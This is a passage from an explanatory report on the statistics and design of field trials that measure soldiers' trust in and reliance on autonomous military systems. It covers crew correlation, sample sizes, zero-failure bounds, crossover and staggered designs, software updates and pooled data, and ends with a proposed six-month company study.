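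Reviewers would need to see the original data as well as the report, and they might have to do so soon, because the Common Rule requires institutions to keep research records for only three years after a study ends, although other rules can extend that. A robot may stay in service for 20 years, so the records of how its first crews used it could be gone by the time operators start making an unexpected kind of mistake.

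## Small samples, fair comparisons and systems that change

Most trials of autonomous equipment involve very few people, and keeping the records for longer doesn't change that. The Fort Carson trial had 12 soldiers, and the largest of the six events at which Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data had 26. A small group can be enough to find a fault. If even one commander's touchscreen stops responding in cool weather, the touchscreen has a problem. Small groups are much less useful for estimating how often something happens or determining which of two systems operators use better.

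### Why 12 soldiers can count as seven

Members of a crew see the same faults, hear each other's complaints and answer to the same commander, so their trust ratings tend to be similar. Statisticians describe this similarity with a within-crew correlation, r. It is 0 if crewmates are no more alike than soldiers from different crews, and 1 if they always give the same rating. The design effect shows how much the similarity increases the variance of an average:

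design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of people in each crew. For crews of three with a correlation of 0.4, it is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Dividing the number of soldiers by the design effect gives the number of unrelated soldiers who would provide the same information. Twelve soldiers in four such crews therefore count as about seven.

The formula comes from adding up the ratings in a crew. If three ratings are unrelated, the variance of their sum is three times the variance of one rating. If they have a correlation of 0.4, each of the three soldiers also shares variation with two crewmates, which adds 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4. The variance of the sum is then 5.4 times the variance of one rating instead of 3 times, and 5.4 / 3 = 1.8.

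Recruiting more crews is therefore better than recruiting larger ones. With the same correlation, 12 soldiers in two crews of six count as only four independent soldiers. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If ratings within a platoon of 30 correlate at 0.1, the platoon counts as fewer than eight independent soldiers. Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance and can estimate it only roughly from a handful of crews, so teams that publish their estimates help others plan.

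The penalty applies to averages and to comparisons between crews. It mostly disappears when researchers compare a crew with itself, because whatever the crewmates have in common affects both sides of the comparison.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose researchers give one display to one group of operators and a different display to another, and compare the groups' average trust. They first have to decide how small a difference they want to be able to detect. Psychologists often call half a standard deviation a medium difference. If ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, that is 0.6 points. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

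n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the displays made no difference, chance would push the result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 provides 80 percent power, meaning that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

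For a medium difference, the formula gives 63 people per group. Correcting for an estimated standard deviation raises this to 64, or 128 operators in total if their results are independent. If they work in crews of three, with a correlation of 0.4 between crewmates' results, and each crew uses only one display, the design effect raises the total to about 230, which is more soldiers than many army companies have. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

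The Armaments Center's live-fire event had 18 drone users in three groups. If the groups were equal, each had six soldiers, and a comparison of two groups would have had at least 80 percent power only for differences of at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which would probably be obvious without statistics.

Small studies can also overstate effects. With six people in each group, a difference has to reach about 1.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result will be more than twice that size. A programme that runs ten small trials and publicises only the one significant result will probably mislead its readers, even if everyone involved was honest about the data.

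Comparing people with themselves allows a much smaller sample. If the same operators use both displays and their two ratings correlate at 0.6, fewer than 30 operators are enough to detect a medium difference.

### No failures in 30 trials

A programme office might report that a robot completed 30 trials without a failure, or that operators caught all 30 of the errors researchers introduced. Either result sounds reassuring, but the true failure rate could still be quite high. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

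(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 trials, p is about 9.5 percent. A robot that fails on nearly one mission in ten could plausibly complete 30 missions without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer and is easier to do on a test range.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, or about 473 if one trial fails. These figures assume that the trials resemble the conditions of service. Thirty runs over the same course on the same sunny afternoon provide less evidence about performance in service than 30 runs under the varied conditions the system will face.

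The requirement is especially hard to meet for operators. Software can process 299 recorded scenes overnight, but a crew that meets 299 seeded errors in a week will learn to expect them. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that autonomous systems often have uses too complex to test completely before deployment, and that many serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuing to test after acceptance, with continuous monitoring of fielded systems, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. This testing costs money and can interrupt a unit's ordinary work, but it is probably the only way to get enough trials.

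### Comparing crews fairly

The most direct way to find out whether a system helps a crew is to have the crew do the same job with and without it. To learn whether the crew relies on the system well, researchers also need to test the system alone. A crew may do better with a target-recognition aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone.

Crews improve with practice, which can distort comparisons. In an invented example, crews average 60 points on their first attempt at a reconnaissance course without a drone. The drone adds 5 points, and having done the course before adds 8. If every crew does the course first without the drone and then with it, the average rises from 60 to 73, and the drone appears to add 13 points.

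A crossover design deals with this by having a randomly chosen half of the crews start with the drone. These crews score 65 with the drone and then 68 without it, so the drone appears to lower their score by 3 points. The average of +13 and −3 is +5, the drone's true effect. The practice effect cancels out because it raises the drone's apparent effect in one group and lowers it in the other.

A crossover design cancels the effect of practice only if practice helps both groups equally. A crew that starts with the drone may learn from the air where the enemy hides, then use that knowledge on foot. Using different but equally difficult courses reduces this problem. Trust is harder to reset, because soldiers who have watched a drone fly into a tree carry that experience into later trials. Crossovers are therefore better for studying performance than first impressions.

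Staggered introduction suits longer studies. Several platoons start without the system and receive it at different times, in an order drawn by lot. Suppose the first platoon's average score rises from 60 to 72 in the month after it receives the system, while the waiting platoons' average rises from 60 to 66. The system's estimated effect is 6 points, because the first platoon would probably have gained the other 6 without it, from better weather or more training. Commanders may accept this design more readily than a permanent control group, since every platoon eventually gets the equipment.

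The number of platoons limits how sure researchers can be of their results. Three platoons can receive a system in only six different orders, so even if the system had no effect, the results would fit the actual order best one time in six. With four platoons there are 24 orders, and the probability falls to about 4 percent. Platoons can also influence each other. If the first one to receive a drone complains about it, the others may distrust it before it arrives, so researchers should also measure trust in the waiting platoons.

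### What can pass for distrust

Operators override new equipment for many reasons. In another invented example, researchers look at 100 calls a recognition aid made in its first week and 100 from its eighth, with correct and incorrect calls in both samples. They ask operators privately about the reason for each override.

| Reason for overriding | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out the controls | 10 | 0 |
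| Unsure how to accept a call | 8 | 1 |
| Screen had frozen | 7 | 2 |
| Thought the call was wrong | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | **30** | **12** |

Operators disagreed with the aid more often in week 8 than in week 1, even though total overrides fell by more than half. Most of the early overrides came from curiosity, inexperience and a faulty screen, and these became less common while operators were learning to question the aid. The fall in the total could therefore be misread as growing trust. Whether the operators were right to question the aid would depend on which calls they rejected.

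Novelty can also have the opposite effect, because soldiers may fly a new drone at every opportunity for fun. In a two-week trial, researchers would mistake this for enthusiasm for the system. A longer trial is needed to show whether soldiers still fly the drone in the second month, when carrying it has become a chore.

Differences in training time can make a good system look bad. An experienced scout may have spent five years learning to search with binoculars and only five days learning to search with a drone. Suppose crews consistently score 80 with the old method, but with the drone they score 60 in the first week, 72 in the third and 84 in the eighth. A two-week trial would favour the old method, and soldiers who rejected the drone during the trial would have chosen sensibly given their limited experience with it. Researchers should continue the trial until scores level off, or at least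 report that scores were still rising when it ended.

King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) reports that trust in these systems is underdeveloped within the armed forces and that there is little research on it. It concludes that closing these gaps requires consistent, long-term engagement, which is also a good argument for longer studies. But the system is more likely to change during a longer study.

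### Can soldiers trust a machine that changes?

A learning system can change either when its developers retrain the model and distribute it as an update, or when the system adjusts its own model while in use. The Department of Defense calls the second kind dynamic learning and notes that it is not yet widespread. Its guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible at first. Testers would have to work out whether the change was sensible and how it would affect missions on other brown terrain, such as a dirt road the unit needs.

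Test results for a system that keeps learning describe its performance only at the time of the test. The department warns that this performance can drift away from what the unit needs, and that new learning can eventually replace nearly all of the original training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rare but important situations are at greatest risk because everyday use doesn't refresh the system's training on them. An operator who once watched the vehicle handle an ambush well may still trust it to do so long after it has lost the ability.

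Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *"Trust but Verify"* that there is a deeper problem. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish two kinds of trust. "Thin" trust rests on knowing what something will do. It works in familiar situations and is all a soldier needs in a rifle. "Thick" trust rests on knowing why someone acts as they do. Soldiers need it in each other because battle keeps producing situations that training did not cover, and a soldier who understands a comrade's values and priorities can anticipate how the comrade will respond to them.

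Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon that plans or learns does not qualify for either kind of trust. It can behave in new ways even in familiar situations, so soldiers can't always know what it will do. It also doesn't have human beliefs and desires, so soldiers may not be able to understand it the way they understand each other. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. A system that adapts by learning is the hardest case because its past behaviour is a weaker guide to its future behaviour.

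This is a philosophical argument rather than an experimental result, and its weakest point is probably how much predictability it requires. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile. A commander can tolerate not knowing the robot's route if it reliably reaches every corner, but can't tolerate not knowing whom it will treat as hostile. Danks himself describes the predictability that matters as relative to what the user intended, which allows for a machine that varies its movements but reliably produces the intended result.

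Researchers could test how much each kind of unpredictability matters. Two groups of operators would supervise robots with the same success rate, but one group's robots would always take the same route while the other group's would vary it. If both groups trusted their robots equally, unpredictable movement alone would not be what lowers trust. They could then repeat the experiment with robots that vary in what they classify as a threat.

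Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust and think all of them may be necessary. A specialist soldier could act as the system's handler, much as soldiers handle military dogs. The system could train with its whole unit, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. The first two are attractive because they would give soldiers long experience with the system. But if an update changes how it behaves, some of what the handler and the unit have learned will be out of date, and they may not know which part.

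The British training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, produced with the defence laboratory Dstl, summarises their article but describes the remedies as operator training, transparent design and ongoing evaluation. It pairs each with a requirement in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, which calls for assessment of AI systems throughout their lives.

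### Frozen versions, disclosed changes and retesting

A practical reply to Roff and Danks is that armed forces can control when a system changes. Developers can freeze each version so that the model does not learn between releases. They can then tell operators what each new release changes and retest the system before anyone relies on it. A frozen system can still surprise its operators when it encounters something new, but they can learn how it usually behaves, and its test results continue to apply to the software they are using.

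Disclosure has to be useful to an operator. An operator can work out what to check from "Finds more vehicles under camouflage nets, but now mistakes some farm trailers for launchers", but not from "Improved detection performance". Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier in a partly uncrewed convoy, who needs to know what the other trucks will do if they meet an obstacle. After an update, researchers could ask drivers that question and compare their answers with what the trucks now do. Drivers who give the old answer haven't understood the change, even if they signed a form confirming they had read about it.

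Retesting has to include operators because the human-machine team can perform worse even when the machine improves. Suppose that the old version of an aid makes 20 errors in 200 calls, all of them at night, and that operators never reject a correct call. Operators have learned when the errors occur, so they check every night call and catch 16 of the errors, which leaves 4. The new version makes only 10 errors in 200 calls, but 5 of them occur in daylight. Operators still check only at night, when they catch 4 of the 5 errors, and they miss all 5 in daylight. The errors that get past the operators have risen from 4 to 6, but a test of the software alone would show only that the aid's errors had halved.

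The operators in this example did not become careless. Their trust was well calibrated to a system that no longer existed.

Fully retesting a system after every update takes many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that an aid fails less than about 1 percent of the time in one condition, a unit needs 299 trials without a failure. With monthly updates, that becomes 3,588 trials a year, and adding night and fog would triple the number. Developers can rerun much of this testing automatically with recorded data. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends including earlier failures in these tests to check that the new version handles them correctly. Operators can then concentrate on the conditions where the software's errors have changed.

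Freezing a system also has a military disadvantage. If an enemy starts using a new decoy, a frozen aid will keep making the same mistake until the next release. The department notes that trustworthy systems with dynamic learning could have significant advantages over static ones in a rapidly changing battle. A reasonable compromise for many systems would be to collect data continuously but release changes in tested batches, with a faster process for urgent changes and the ability to return to the previous version. If a system must learn during a mission, developers could save copies of the model at set times so that testers can at least identify which version made a given decision.

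These arrangements have to be part of the design. Tate argues that how a machine interacts with people depends on its hardware and software, and that later changes to training or the interface generally can't fix a poor design. If the software never recorded its own version, nobody can recover it from the logs afterwards.

On balance, freezing and retesting answer much of Roff and Danks's argument when a system changes only through updates. They restore the conditions for thin trust, in the situations that testers have covered. They help less in situations that nobody anticipated, where soldiers would need to know the machine's priorities, and hardly at all with a weapon that rewrites its own model during a battle.

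### How pooled data can hide a decline

Researchers with few data are tempted to combine results from different software versions. Suppose that a unit requires its operators to reject at least 70 percent of an aid's wrong calls:

| | Wrong calls | Rejected by operators | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Version 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| **Combined** | **50** | **36** | **72%** |

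The combined figure meets the requirement, although operators are missing most of the errors in the version they now use. Version 1 dominates the average because it was in service longer. If the unit keeps adding new results to the old ones, the average may take months to fall below 70 percent, and another update could arrive first.

Separating the versions leaves only 10 wrong calls for version 2, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Still, if the versions were the same and the calls were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. That is enough to justify a few more days of testing before a mission depends on the new version.

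Trends can mislead in a similar way. The Department of Defense recommends plotting measures such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and fitting a growth curve to predict when a system will be good enough. In a common reliability model, the total number of failures after t hours is λtᵝ, where λ sets the scale and β is below 1 if failures are becoming rarer. If a robot fails 10 times in its first 100 hours and 4 times in the next 100, the total grows by a factor of 1.4 when the hours double. If the pattern continues, doubling the hours again will bring the total to 14 × 1.4 = 19.6, or about 5.6 more failures in the next 200 hours.

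The prediction depends on the pattern continuing. The department warns that an unsuitable model can produce unreliable results, and that most models don't account for changes in the environment. A robot that has improved steadily in a forest may start failing often in a desert. An update can also suddenly raise or lower reliability, so the plot should mark every release. For a team of people and machines, separate plots of the software alone, the operators alone and the two together are useful, because the team's score can rise while the software gets worse if its operators get better at compensating for it.

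### A six-month study of one company

An army could do much of this with one company and a small research team. Suppose the company has four platoons, each with four drone crews of three, making 16 crews and 48 operators. The crews' unarmed drones can search by themselves, and a recognition aid labels the vehicles the drones find as hostile or not hostile. Soldiers could decline to take part in the research.

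The crews work without the aid for the first four weeks. The platoons then receive it in random order, at the start of weeks 5, 7, 9 and 11. The developers freeze the software until the end of week 18. At the start of week 19, two randomly chosen crews in each platoon receive an update that has already passed its software tests. The other crews keep the old version until the end of week 26. Each crew can see on its screen which version it has.

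Every two weeks, each crew searches a course with 40 vehicles or full-size decoys whose identities the researchers know. Once a crew has the aid, it uses the aid for 20 of them and works without it for the other 20. Half of the crews start with the aid, and the two halves swap order at the next session. The researchers move the vehicles each time and run the video through the software separately to see how the aid would have done alone. About 4 of the aid's 20 calls are wrong, including both its own mistakes and errors the researchers planted. Each crew takes under an hour, so a round takes two or three days on the range.

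Each call produces one record:

| What to record | Detail | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The exact release, and any settings the crew changed | 2.1, standard settings |
| Mode | Who or what was steering and searching | Automatic search |
| System output | The call, its stated confidence and the time it appeared | Hostile, 84 percent, 10:14:06 |
| Operator action | Accept, reject or no response, with the time | Rejected, 10:14:12 |
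| Ground truth | What was really there, or "unknown" | Civilian truck |
| Communications state | Working, delayed or lost, with the length of any delay | Two-second delay |
| Workload | The operator's rating for that run | 60 out of 100 |
| Trust rating | The operator's rating for that run | 5 out of 7 |

The researchers also need a code for each operator and crew, and a list of faults. Operators rate workload and trust once per run, since asking after every call would interrupt the task. They should also rate trust before the run. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes a baseline survey before a mission and behavioural measures during it, because trust can shift gradually as well as after an obvious failure. It also points out that how much trust a team needs changes with the task. An operator may trust the aid enough to let it search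 a field but not a village, and a single rating for the whole day would hide this.

The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests additional measures for human-autonomy teams. They cover whether everyone knows who has control and how to hand it over, whether the operator notices what is happening, understands it and can predict what comes next, and whether the team shares information in time. The guidebook doesn't set pass marks or sample sizes for these measures. In the proposed study, researchers could pause a few runs, ask operators where the drone is, what it is doing and what it will do next, and check the answers against the logs.

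Each research question needs its own comparison:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does trust follow reliability? | The same operators' ratings after runs in daylight and at dusk, against the aid's accuracy in each |
| Does reliance improve results? | Each crew with the aid, the same crew without it, and the aid alone |
| What changes with experience? | Crews over time on the frozen version, alongside platoons that received it later |
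| Do people and units differ? | Repeated results from each crew on the same version in similar conditions |
| Do trust and reliance hold up under stress and lost communications? | Runs with and without a tight time limit or an interrupted link, in random order |
| What happens when the system changes? | Updated crews and crews on the old version in the same weeks, each against its own earlier results |

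In the final comparison, eight crews would use each version. Each crew would face four wrong calls in each of the last four sessions, for a total of 128 per version. If a crew's results on its 16 wrong calls correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 2.5, and the 128 calls are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. The study could then detect a fall in the share caught from 80 percent to about 54 percent, but it would probably miss a fall to 70 percent. Adjusting for each crew's earlier results should allow it to detect smaller falls. The researchers would need to seed the same wrong calls in both versions, because otherwise a difference might only show that one version's wrong calls are easier to spot.

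The study would provide weaker evidence about differences between platoons, because there are only four, and one company can't represent an army. Time limits and interrupted links are also milder than the pressures of combat. Soldiers will leave, drones will break, and crews on the old version will hear about the new one, so the researchers should write down in advance how they will handle each problem. They should also decide what would make them stop the study early, such as crews on the new version missing twice as many errors as those on the old one in two consecutive sessions.

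Over the six months, the crews would make about 3,000 decisions with the aid, including about 600 where the aid's call was wrong. The company should keep the course layouts and the seeded errors afterwards. When the next update arrives, a few crews could repeat some of the sessions in a week, and the researchers would already know how well those crews did with the old version.
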